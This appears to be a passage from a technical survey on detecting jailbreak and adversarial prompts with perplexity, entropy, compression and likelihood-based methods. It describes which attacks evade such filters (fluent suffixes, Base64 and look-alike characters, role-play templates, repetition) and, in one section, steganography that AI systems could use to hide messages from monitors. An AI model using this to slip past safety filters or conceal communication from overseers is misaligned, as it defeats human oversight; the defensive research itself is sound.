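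In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that such prompts had very high perplexity under GPT-2, but that a plain perplexity threshold flagged too many ordinary prompts. A classifier trained on both perplexity and length in tokens resolved the false positives and still caught most of the attacks, but training it required examples of attacks.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set the threshold of a perplexity filter without using any attacks, at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench. A second version of the filter split each prompt into windows of ten tokens and flagged the prompt if any window had a higher perplexity than every window in AdvBench. With five models, at most 1% of the GCG attacks passed the plain filter and none passed the windowed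 one. By design, every harmful request in AdvBench passed both filters.

The plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and the windowed filter wrongly flagged 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model. AdvBench requests are short and similar in style, so more varied prompts can easily exceed their highest perplexity. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting one prompt in ten untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

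Jain and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to the filter by making the search favour low perplexity. At the highest perplexity weight that left the attack effective, almost all attacks passed the plain filter but only 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens raised that share to 32%. They concluded that evading the filter could be hard, because finding a suffix that was both fluent and effective was difficult with this search. Later methods, such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, overcame much of this difficulty by building fluent suffixes from the start.

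Perplexity filters have accordingly done worse in tests with readable attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes Google's tests of a perplexity filter against instructions hidden in emails.

According to that 2025 paper, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that produces readable text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined an attack called BEAST on 21 example prompts. The attack raised the average perplexity of only nine prompts, and raised the highest perplexity within the prompt for only two. Perplexity also varied so much from prompt to prompt that any single threshold would have given many false alarms or missed many attacks.

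### NVIDIA's two checks

Perplexity filters are available in software that operators can install. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents two in NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding safety checks to AI systems. Both use a version of GPT-2 to compute perplexity.

The first check applies to prompts of more than 20 words. It measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of the prompt separately, because GCG strings usually appear at one end, and flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. This default threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts, so it necessarily catches 49 of those 50. The false positive rate was 0.04% on ordinary prompts from several public datasets.

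This rate is far lower than Jain and colleagues' 6% to 9%, mainly because of how NVIDIA chose the threshold. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the level of the strangest familiar prompts, so it flags anything stranger. NVIDIA set its threshold at the level of the least strange examples of a known attack. This lets many unusual but harmless prompts through, but it can also let through new attacks that are less strange than GCG.

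The second check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags values above 89.79. It therefore flags long, predictable text, whereas a detector of unfamiliar prompts would flag unpredictable text. Many jailbreaks written by people are long stories or role-play instructions in fluent English, which may be why the check works at all. It caught 31% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 7.4%. NVIDIA inspected the false positives and found that some were mislabelled and many resembled the system prompts developers write to instruct a model.

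NVIDIA intends both checks for English only and warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. Other work with small models has found similar weaknesses. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a perplexity-based detector of machine-written text, did worse on multilingual text with GPT-2 than with GPT-Neo, which has more varied training data. Haddadi and Teahan, in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, tested a newer model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, as a compressor in eight languages. Relative to the best traditional compressor, it did more than three times worse on other languages than on English. An ordinary question can therefore look like an attack if it is in a language the model handles badly.

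### Detecting a change within the prompt

An attack with a fluent suffix may have the same average perplexity as an ordinary prompt, but the text may still change character where the suffix begins. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) looks for this change by tracking entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token before that token is processed. Perplexity depends instead on how unlikely the actual tokens are under the model.

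The detector first computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt, which is the same for every user. The median and typical spread of these values serve as a baseline. For each token t of the user's prompt, the detector then computes Z, the number of spreads by which the entropy exceeds the median, and updates a running total:

W(t) = max{0, W(t − 1) + Z(t)}.

The total can't fall below zero, so ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a lasting rise accumulates. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 4, in which a suffix begins at the fifth token:

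| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| W | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

No single value of Z is unusual, but the total reaches the threshold at the ninth token. The total was last zero at the fourth token, so the detector places the start of the suffix at the fifth.

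Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the method on six open models, with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each. The attacks came from five methods, including GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST. The researchers chose the harmless prompts, half of them multilingual questions and half English-style instructions, so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of the three most fluent attack methods. Plain perplexity was therefore useless by design, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51. The table compares the change detector with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model. (Flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.67.)

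| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Change detector, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Change detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The change detector is clearly better on three models and about equal on the others. It is also better at locating the attack. On Llama-2-7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks where it fired only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. The other 20% were harmless. Together with the F1 score, this implies a false positive rate of around 20%, so the detector is too imprecise to block prompts by itself.

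Most of the improvement comes from the running total. On Llama-2-7B, replacing entropy with the code length of each actual token raised the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.87, while code length without the running total reached only 0.73 to 0.74. The compressed length of a prompt therefore contains a usable signal of a fluent attack, provided the detector tracks how the length accumulates from token to token instead of averaging it.

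When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one attack method and then tested on that method, average F1 scores fell sharply, to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below those of windowed perplexity. Part of the drop is probably due to the mix of prompts, since a test on one method has far fewer attacks relative to harmless prompts. In a closely related configuration of the detector, the AUROC stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, which suggests that the ranking of prompts carries over to new attacks better than the threshold does.

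Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the detector as a gate in front of Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter. Only prompts with a high enough score go to Llama Guard, and the rest count as harmless. On a separate stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, the gate cut calls to the first version of Llama Guard by 42% and to the second by 34%, with no loss in F1. These are the largest reductions among settings whose F1 scores round to the same best value. The setting with the strictly highest F1 cut calls by 22% and 17%.

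Every attack in the test stream had an optimized suffix, so the test could not show how such a gate handles harmful requests written entirely in plain language. Many harmful requests are like this, and they might show no lasting rise in entropy. The gate would then pass them without a Llama Guard check. It would be safer to run the safety filter on every prompt and use the detector to decide which ones need a further check.

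### Language models in the normalized compression distance

Language models compress text very well, so they might also improve NCD. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) tested this by replacing gzip with RWKV, a 169-million-parameter language model. The tests classified texts by their nearest labelled examples, with 5 to 100 examples per class and 100 test texts in each of five trials.

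| Dataset | gzip, compressed size | RWKV, compressed size | Accuracy of RWKV relative to gzip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 78.5% | 24.8% | Higher |
| 20News | 59.3% | 20.4% | About equal |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 82.4% | 24.8% | Lower |

RWKV compressed AG News and DBpedia equally well, and gzip's compressed sizes for the two were also similar, but RWKV classified one dataset better than gzip did and the other worse. GPT-2 and OPT, two other small language models, showed the same pattern. The compressor lzma is another counterexample. Its fixed overhead made the short texts in both datasets larger, but it classified them about as well as gzip did.

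In their later survey, Hurwitz and colleagues suggest an explanation. The joined texts that NCD requires, such as a news story followed abruptly by an unrelated one, are unlike most of a language model's training data, so the model may fail to use the first text when predicting the second. Repeated strings alone, which are enough for gzip, may also save a language model few bits. The model saves bits only if the first text makes the tokens of the second more likely, and it can already predict many common words and phrases without the first text.

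With GPT-2, NCD classified better than distances between embeddings from the same model, but with OPT it did much worse.

### Hidden messages

Perplexity can stand in for complexity only if it rises when a text carries more information. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, tested this with steganography, which hides a secret message in an innocent-looking text. AI systems could use steganography to communicate without the people who monitor them knowing.

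Shportko argues that hiding a message must make a text more complex. If M is the original text, P the message and M′ the rewritten text, then

K(M′) ≥ K(M) + K(P) − O(log n),

where n is the combined length of M and M′. The reasoning is that a program can recover both the original text and the message from the rewritten one, so the rewritten text must contain the information in both.

The bound applies only to schemes that allow the original text to be reconstructed, which is a stronger assumption than being able to recover the hidden message. Suppose a writer tosses a coin to choose between "big" and "large". If a secret bit decides the choice instead, a reader can recover the bit but cannot tell which word the coin would have picked. The text contains no more information than before, so its complexity need not rise.

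In the experiment, a Claude model rewrote sentences from a science-fiction novel so that each encoded three bits by evoking one of eight colours. For red, for example, it changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort". Another model identified the colours with 95.7% accuracy. Shportko then had a model paraphrase the 300 rewritten texts, which cut the accuracy to 54.8%, and compared the two versions using the Binoculars score. This score divides a text's log perplexity under one model by a similar quantity computed from two models, to correct for text that is hard to predict in any case.

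The average score was 1.65 with the message intact and 1.34 after paraphrasing. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance (t = 5.11), but it may not be due to the message. Shportko compared the encoded texts with paraphrases instead of with the originals, and a language model's paraphrase tends to be predictable whether or not it removes a message. More than half of the colours also survived the paraphrasing. The score fell in only 63.3% of the pairs, so someone who had both versions and picked the one with the higher score as the encoded one would be wrong more than a third of the time. A real detector would have only one version to judge.

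## Correcting a model's likelihood for the complexity of the input

A perplexity filter relies on a language model assigning low probability to unfamiliar text. Experiments with images show that this can fail badly, because some models assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to their training images. One remedy is to subtract each input's compressed length from the model's code length for that input. It has a sound theoretical basis, but its results on images are mixed. It is unlikely to work on prompts unless the model is fitted to the filter's training data.

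### The likelihood puzzle

Generative models learn to produce data that resemble their training data, and many also assign any input a probability, called its likelihood. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Unexpectedly, it assigned higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 images.

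Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, traced the puzzle to complexity. They trained two models on CIFAR-10. Glow turns an image into random noise through a series of reversible steps, while PixelCNN++ predicts one pixel after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. The simpler the images were, the fewer bits PixelCNN++ needed for them:

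| Images | Average cost (bits per colour value) |
|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.25 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.55 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.19 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.21 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 2.42 |
| Random noise | 8.22 |

In a controlled test, the researchers averaged random noise into increasingly large blocks of uniform colour, and the likelihood rose steadily. For the models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed length was between −0.90 and −0.96. On SVHN, Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083 and compressed length alone, which requires no training, had 0.077, so both scores rank the images almost exactly the wrong way round. Reversing the scores would not help, because the detector would then accept random noise.

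A single upper threshold on code length, whether the code comes from a model or from gzip, therefore misses inputs that are more regular than the training data, such as the earlier prompt that repeats "zq" 100 times. A two-sided test also flags unusually short codes, because it measures how far an input's code length is from the training average in either direction. This test raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN to 0.845 but reached only 0.458 on faces, which take about as many bits to encode as photographs like those in the training data.

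Two-sided tests also penalise familiar inputs that are simple. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) ran one on a newer model, and the test ranked CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most unfamiliar images.

### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà and colleagues' score compares the model's code length with a compressor's:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to x and L(x) is the compressed length in bits. (For images, they divide both terms by the number of colour values.) A higher score means a less familiar input. The formula follows from comparing two explanations of x:

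1. Because code lengths correspond to probabilities, a compressor that encodes x in L(x) bits implies a probability of p₀(x) = 2^(−L(x)).
2. Suppose that x came either from the model's distribution or from the compressor's, and that both were equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the compressor are p₀(x)/p(x).
3. The logarithm of these odds is log₂ p₀(x) − log₂ p(x) = −L(x) − log₂ p(x), which is S(x).

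A positive score means that the general-purpose compressor encodes the input in fewer bits than the trained model does. A single-colour image needs few bits under the model but even fewer under the compressor, so it no longer looks familiar once the score corrects for complexity.

The table shows AUROCs for the models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF, a modern image compressor:

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
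|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

CIFAR-100 contains the same sort of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but mostly of other things. PixelCNN++ hardly detects the CIFAR-100 images even with the correction. Glow appears to do better, with a score of 0.736, but Serrà and colleagues compared these images with the ones Glow had trained on. New CIFAR-10 photographs should score 0.5 but scored 0.618 in the same comparison, so part of the 0.736 only reflects whether an image was in Glow's training set. The CIFAR-100 result is the most relevant to safety filters, because a new kind of harmful request in everyday English also differs from familiar prompts more in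 content than in form.

The choice of compressor can greatly change the result. For a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing, the AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.493 with JPEG2000, 0.841 with PNG and 0.997 with FLIF. Serrà and colleagues also report that a larger Glow model raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.783 to 0.950, supposedly using PNG for both models. But in their comparison of compressors, the larger model scored 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF, so most of that gain probably came from the compressor.

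### When the correction backfires

Bomatter and colleagues retested the score with PNG and newer flow models, and compared unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the model had not trained on:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 |
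| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The correction helped the model trained on CIFAR-10 and made the other two worse. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) found an even larger failure with Glow and JPEG2000. Their model trained on SVHN scored 0.081 on CIFAR-10.

A likely reason is that the score always subtracts the whole compressed length. If the compressor's bit count rises faster with complexity than the model's does, the score overcorrects. Suppose a simple familiar image takes 2 bits per value under the model and 3 under the compressor, while a complex foreign image takes 4 and 6. The familiar image then scores −1 and the foreign one −2, so the foreign image looks more familiar.

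Osada and colleagues instead estimated the relationship between complexity and likelihood from the training data. They measured both for each training image, fitted a simple statistical model to the pairs, and flagged images whose pair was unusual under that model. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, their method scored at least 0.83 on all twelve test collections, whereas Serrà and colleagues' method scored below 0.6 on four of them. An operator could do the same with prompts, using the language model's code length and the gzip length as the two measurements.

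### Atypicality

The idea of comparing two codes is older than Serrà and colleagues' score. Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, call a sequence atypical if it takes fewer bits to encode on its own than with the best code for typical data:

C_t(x) − C_a(x) > 0,

where C_t(x) is the length under the typical code and C_a(x) is the length on its own.

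The test needs both a sequence's length under the code for typical data and its length under its own best code. Suppose that a third of the bits in typical data are 1s, and that two thirds of the bits in a new sequence are. Each kind of data takes 0.92 bits per symbol under its own best code, so that length alone can't tell them apart. But the new sequence takes 1.25 bits per symbol under the typical code, and the difference of 0.33 bits shows that it is atypical. For fair coin flips, the length under the typical code is useless by itself. Every sequence of 1,000 flips takes 1,000 bits under that code, including 1,000 heads in a row, so only the length under the sequence's own code shows how regular it is.

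Høst-Madsen and colleagues count everything a decoder would need, including the length of the sequence and a signal that a special code follows, because otherwise one could find a code that compresses almost any sequence. In their simplest case, these extras add about τ + 1.5 log₂ l bits for a sequence of l bits, where τ is larger if one expects atypical sequences to be rarer. With τ = 10, a sequence with two thirds 1s must be at least 57 bits long for the test to flag it. In return, the test flags a sequence of 100 fair coin flips at most about twice in a million times.

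They also explain why even an ideal version of NCD could not do this job. Two random sequences from the same source share nothing that helps compress them, so they are as far apart as sequences from different sources. Two ordinary prompts can also have almost no wording in common.

### Randomness deficiency

The theoretical ideal replaces the compressor with Kolmogorov complexity:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x).

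This quantity is called the randomness deficiency of x. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, argues that it is the right measure of whether x plausibly came from P. If x came from P, the code made for P should be almost as short as the shortest description of x. If a much shorter description exists, x has a pattern that P does not account for.

The same reasoning limits false alarms for a practical score. If S(x) is at least k bits in total, then p(x) is at most 2^(−k) · 2^(−L(x)). For a self-delimiting code, the values 2^(−L(x)) add up to at most 1 over all possible inputs, so the probabilities of all inputs that score at least k bits add up to at most 2^(−k). If a model described ordinary prompts perfectly, at most about one ordinary prompt in a million would have a gzip code at least 20 bits shorter than the model's code. Real models are imperfect, so an operator can't rely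 on this figure and has to set the threshold from data.

A compressor can miss a pattern in an input, but it can't shorten the input using a pattern that isn't there. A high S is therefore good evidence that the model does not fit the input. A low S is much weaker evidence that the input is familiar, because gzip may have missed a pattern and so overestimated the input's complexity.

Theis calls U a universal critic because it needs no description of the unfamiliar data. For any alternative distribution Q that a program can compute,

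U(x) ≥ log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)] − c,

where c is roughly the number of bits needed to describe Q. The critic is thus as sensitive as a test designed for one particular attack, minus the cost of describing that attack. For a single short prompt, this cost may exceed all the available evidence. Over a batch of prompts from the same source, the evidence adds up while the cost stays the same. A new jailbreak template might therefore be much easier to detect across a hundred prompts than in one.

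### Competing explanations of the puzzle

Serrà and colleagues showed that likelihood depends on the complexity of the input, but they did not show why. One explanation is that the most probable inputs are often unlike anything in the training data. Theis gives the example of a coin that lands heads slightly more often than tails. The most probable sequence of flips is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a fault.

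Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking whether an input is typical instead of probable. For a flow such as Glow, one version of the check measures how far an image lies from the centre of the model's space of random noise, since nearly all familiar images lie at about the same distance. Osada and colleagues found that Glow also placed SVHN's images of house numbers at that distance, and the check scored 0.479. They think a flow pulls simple images towards the centre, where the density is highest, and the house numbers happened to end up as far out as the familiar photographs.

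Theis also notes that a probability density depends on how one represents the data, so changing the scale can change which values look most probable. This complicates work on images but not on prompts, because a language model assigns probabilities, rather than densities, to discrete tokens.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, attribute the counterintuitive likelihoods seen with images to the large number of values in an image and the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. On 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns, plain likelihood from a flow had the best average AUROC of 14 methods, at 0.86. On text embeddings, likelihood scored 0.759 for AG News but 0.501 for film reviews, so it can be a poor detector even if embeddings avoid the counterintuitive behaviour.

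*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) addresses the paradox by distorting each image before computing its likelihood. The distortion is stronger the less the image resembles a stored set of familiar images. The method still worked when the flow model received meaningless noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with stored examples, a reference-set method.

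A better model of the training data is not necessarily a better detector either. Li and colleagues, who object to generative models as a general solution, give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones the same curve centred on 2. The best-fitting model is centred on 0, and its likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model wrongly centred far below 0 would reach 0.921 because it would give high values a low likelihood and low values a high one, but it would fail if the unfamiliar values were low.

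Bomatter and colleagues use a flow to turn each image into noise and test whether the noise looks random, rather than measure the image's likelihood. This is similar to the idea of randomness deficiency. Their method scored 0.946 on SVHN with a model trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.910 on CIFAR-10 with a model trained on CelebA. It requires a reversible map to continuous noise, which ordinary language models don't provide.

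### What happens with prompts

Serrà and colleagues suggest that a lossless text compressor would allow the same correction for text. The difficulty is that a large language model beats gzip on almost everything. The compressed sizes that Delétang and colleagues measured for Llama 2, and for a small model trained only on Wikipedia, imply these values of S in bits per byte:

| Data | S with Llama 2 | S with the small model |
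|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Images | −1.2 | +11.8 |
| Speech recordings | −1.2 | +15.2 |
| Random data | +0.2 | +9.9 |

A threshold of zero would pass even images and speech with Llama 2, but it separates Wikipedia from everything else with the small model, so the narrower model is again the better detector.

Unfamiliar prompts are harder to separate than these data because most of them are still text. The next table gives values in bits per character. Its first four gzip figures come from the invented prompts used earlier to compare scores, and all the other figures are invented. The general model is an ordinary language model, and the fitted model is a copy of it trained further on the filter's prompts.

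| Prompt | gzip | General model | Fitted model | General − gzip | Fitted − gzip | Fitted − general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 200 characters | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −4.2 | −4.4 | −0.2 |
| Familiar, 1,000 characters | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Base64, 268 characters | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | −2.0 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| "zq" repeated 100 times | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
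| Unfamiliar subject, 200 characters | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −4.2 | −3.9 | +0.3 |

S is negative for every prompt, whichever model it uses, so a threshold of zero flags nothing. A threshold of −3 would catch the Base64 prompt and the repeated "zq". The prompt on an unfamiliar subject is harder to catch. The general model gives it the same score as the familiar prompt of equal length, because neither that model nor gzip uses information about the filter's training data. The fitted model separates the two, at −3.9 against −4.4, but the long familiar prompt scores higher than both because gzip works better on long texts. The operator would therefore have to calibrate the threshold on familiar prompts of similar length.

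In the last column, the general model replaces gzip. The effect of length disappears, since both models benefit from a longer text, and the prompt on an unfamiliar subject now has the highest score. But the score for the Base64 prompt is close to zero, because both models assign it a low likelihood.

### A language model in place of the compressor

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested this replacement on real text. They trained Llama 2 further on familiar texts and used the ratio of the original model's probability to the fitted model's as the score. The table gives AUROCs for the version with 7 billion parameters, which saw no unfamiliar texts in this further training:

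| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Legitimate email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The likelihood puzzle thus also occurs in text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score of 0.008 to length, since newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it would remove much of this effect.

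The ratio did worse than likelihood on text messages. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words on purpose. This makes their messages improbable under both models, so the ratio loses much of the signal. Encoded or garbled attacks would probably cause the same problem. Gzip isn't trained on normal spelling, so it may be the better comparison for these attacks, while a general language model may be better for fluent text.

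The ratio failed more seriously on short questions. Zhang and colleagues took MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 trained on mathematics, and tried to detect general questions from two other datasets. The ratio for the question alone scored 0.214 and 0.130, so the general questions looked more familiar than the mathematical ones. Computing the ratio for MetaMath's answer instead raised the scores to 0.638 and 0.614. These scores are still weak, and this approach requires generating a whole answer before deciding whether to trust the filter.

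A filter such as Qwen3Guard can't simply serve as the fitted model, even though it is a language model with further training. Its developers trained it to reproduce labels, which doesn't necessarily make it good at predicting prompts. An operator would probably have to train a separate model on the prompts in the filter's training data, and would need access to that data.

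## Which unfamiliar inputs are caught and which are missed

A compressor compares wording, so it should flag prompts that look unlike the reference set and miss prompts that are new only in what they ask for. Experiments with perplexity mostly support this, although heavy repetition is an exception. Detecting prompts this way also causes false alarms, because many harmless prompts look unusual.

### Style and meaning

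*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides unfamiliar texts into two kinds. In a background shift, the setting or style changes but the clues to the right label stay the same. For example, words like "best" still suggest a positive review when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews. In a semantic shift, the clues change, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. For a safety filter, a known kind of harmful request in a new format is mainly a background shift, while a new kind of harm in everyday English is mainly a semantic shift.

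Arora and colleagues compared two detectors on 14 pairs of datasets. The first used the perplexity of GPT-2 after further training on the familiar texts, which is similar to conditional code length with a very good compressor. The second flagged texts on which a trained classifier had low confidence.

| What changed | Pairs | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background: source of the reviews | 6 | 0.779 to 0.989 | 0.575 to 0.859 |
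| Background: source of the sentence pairs | 6 | 0.680 to 0.967 | 0.451 to 0.787 |
| Semantic: new news topics | 1 | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Semantic: new types of encyclopedia entry | 1 | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity did better than confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts and worse on both semantic shifts. Two semantic shifts are a small sample, but in a further test on news, confidence became a better detector as the researchers moved more topics from the familiar set to the unfamiliar one.

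The background shifts that perplexity detects best often don't reduce the classifier's accuracy. A model trained on sentences from film reviews correctly classified 93.8% of new film-review sentences and 94.4% of business reviews, yet perplexity separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.987. Flagging the business reviews would have prevented few errors. However, in the sentence-pair task, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, two of the shifts reduced accuracy by 12 and 23 points.

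Later work makes the same distinction under different names. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, uses "anomaly detection" for detecting changes in style and similar features, which it calls covariate shift, and "out-of-distribution detection" only for detecting semantic shift. By these definitions, a compressor is mostly an anomaly detector.

### Encoded text and random-looking strings

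Safety filters handle encoded prompts badly. The larger version of Llama Guard caught 72% of a set of 100 unsafe prompts. When Yang and colleagues disguised each prompt in three ways, it caught 50% of them inside a role-play template called SmartGPT, 20% inside program code and 12% in Base64.

A count of characters per token catches nearly all encoded English, as Zychlinski and Kainan measured. For gzip with a reference set, one has to reason from how the compressor works, and the answer depends on the encoding:

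- **Base64** leaves almost nothing to copy, so both the bits per character and the ratio of added bytes to bytes alone should be high.
- **Caesar ciphers and reversed text** keep every repetition in the original, so the compressed length of the prompt alone hardly changes. But few strings match the reference set any longer, so conditional code length should rise.
- **Binary digits** cost little more than one bit each, because there are only two of them. By bits per character, the prompt may look more familiar than plain English. The ratio should still catch it.
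- **Leetspeak** changes only some letters, so the cost should rise by less than with the other encodings.

Look-alike characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, should also raise the score, because they break up strings that gzip could otherwise copy. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, replaced a fifth of the characters in machine-written texts in this way, and 41% of the texts then got past a trained detector of machine writing. Converting the characters back to Latin ones before running the detector cut that to 2%. An operator could score the original prompt, to keep the warning, and give the converted prompt to the safety filter.

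Random-looking strings are the easiest case for perplexity filters, which caught nearly all GCG suffixes in Jain and colleagues' tests. They should be easy for gzip too, if they are long enough. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* that texts of randomly chosen words compressed worse than human- or AI-written texts of similar length. But their random texts had 479 words, and a GCG suffix has about 20 tokens.

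### Heavy repetition

Arora and colleagues also tested perplexity on texts that other researchers had designed to expose classifiers' weaknesses. One set adds the phrase "and true is true" five times to an ordinary sentence. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196 on this set, far worse than guessing. Another set consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence repeats the first but replaces one word with an antonym. The AUROC there was 0.045, meaning that the ordinary pair had the higher perplexity in more than 95% of comparisons.

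Repetitive prompts can be missed even when they are unfamiliar, because a language model assigns a high probability to a phrase it has just read. Gzip's bits per character has the same problem, as with the earlier prompt that repeats "zq". A two-sided test, which flags unusually low scores as well as high ones, should help with both methods. For gzip, it should also help to divide the bytes a prompt adds to the compressed reference text by the bytes it takes up when compressed alone. Neither remedy has a published test on repetitive prompts.

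### Short insertions and long templates

An odd passage has to be long to noticeably change an average. Perplexity scored 0.424 when the added phrase appeared only once and 0.439 on texts with a spelling error in one word. In a more controlled test, Arora and colleagues added Wikipedia text to familiar review sentences and online comments to unfamiliar ones. Detection improved as the additions grew from 25 to 200 words. A compressor that averages over the whole prompt should show the same pattern. Scoring the prompt in short windows helps, as it did for perplexity filters on gibberish, but a short window gives gzip very few bytes to measure.

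Long role-play templates, which typically tell the model to play a character who has no rules, have the opposite problem because the unusual part is most of the prompt but is written in fluent English. A new template should look ordinary when scored by bits per character, or even more familiar than usual, since long texts repeat themselves. It should look strange when scored by total bytes, but so should any long prompt. The closest measurement is for NVIDIA's check for long, predictable prompts, which caught 31% of jailbreaks.

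Once a template is in the reference set, the compressor can copy almost all of it. A later prompt that puts a different request into the same template will score as very familiar, even if the filter has never handled that request. The score mostly reflects the template, but the part that matters for safety may be a single sentence at the end.

### Ordinary English with a new framing

Prompts in fluent English that present a suspect aim in an unfamiliar way are probably the hardest to detect. The closest measurement comes from film reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the verdict. Perplexity scored 0.535 on the edited reviews. Even a word-count classifier trained on both the original and the edited reviews reached only 0.775, so the wording contained little that any detector could use.

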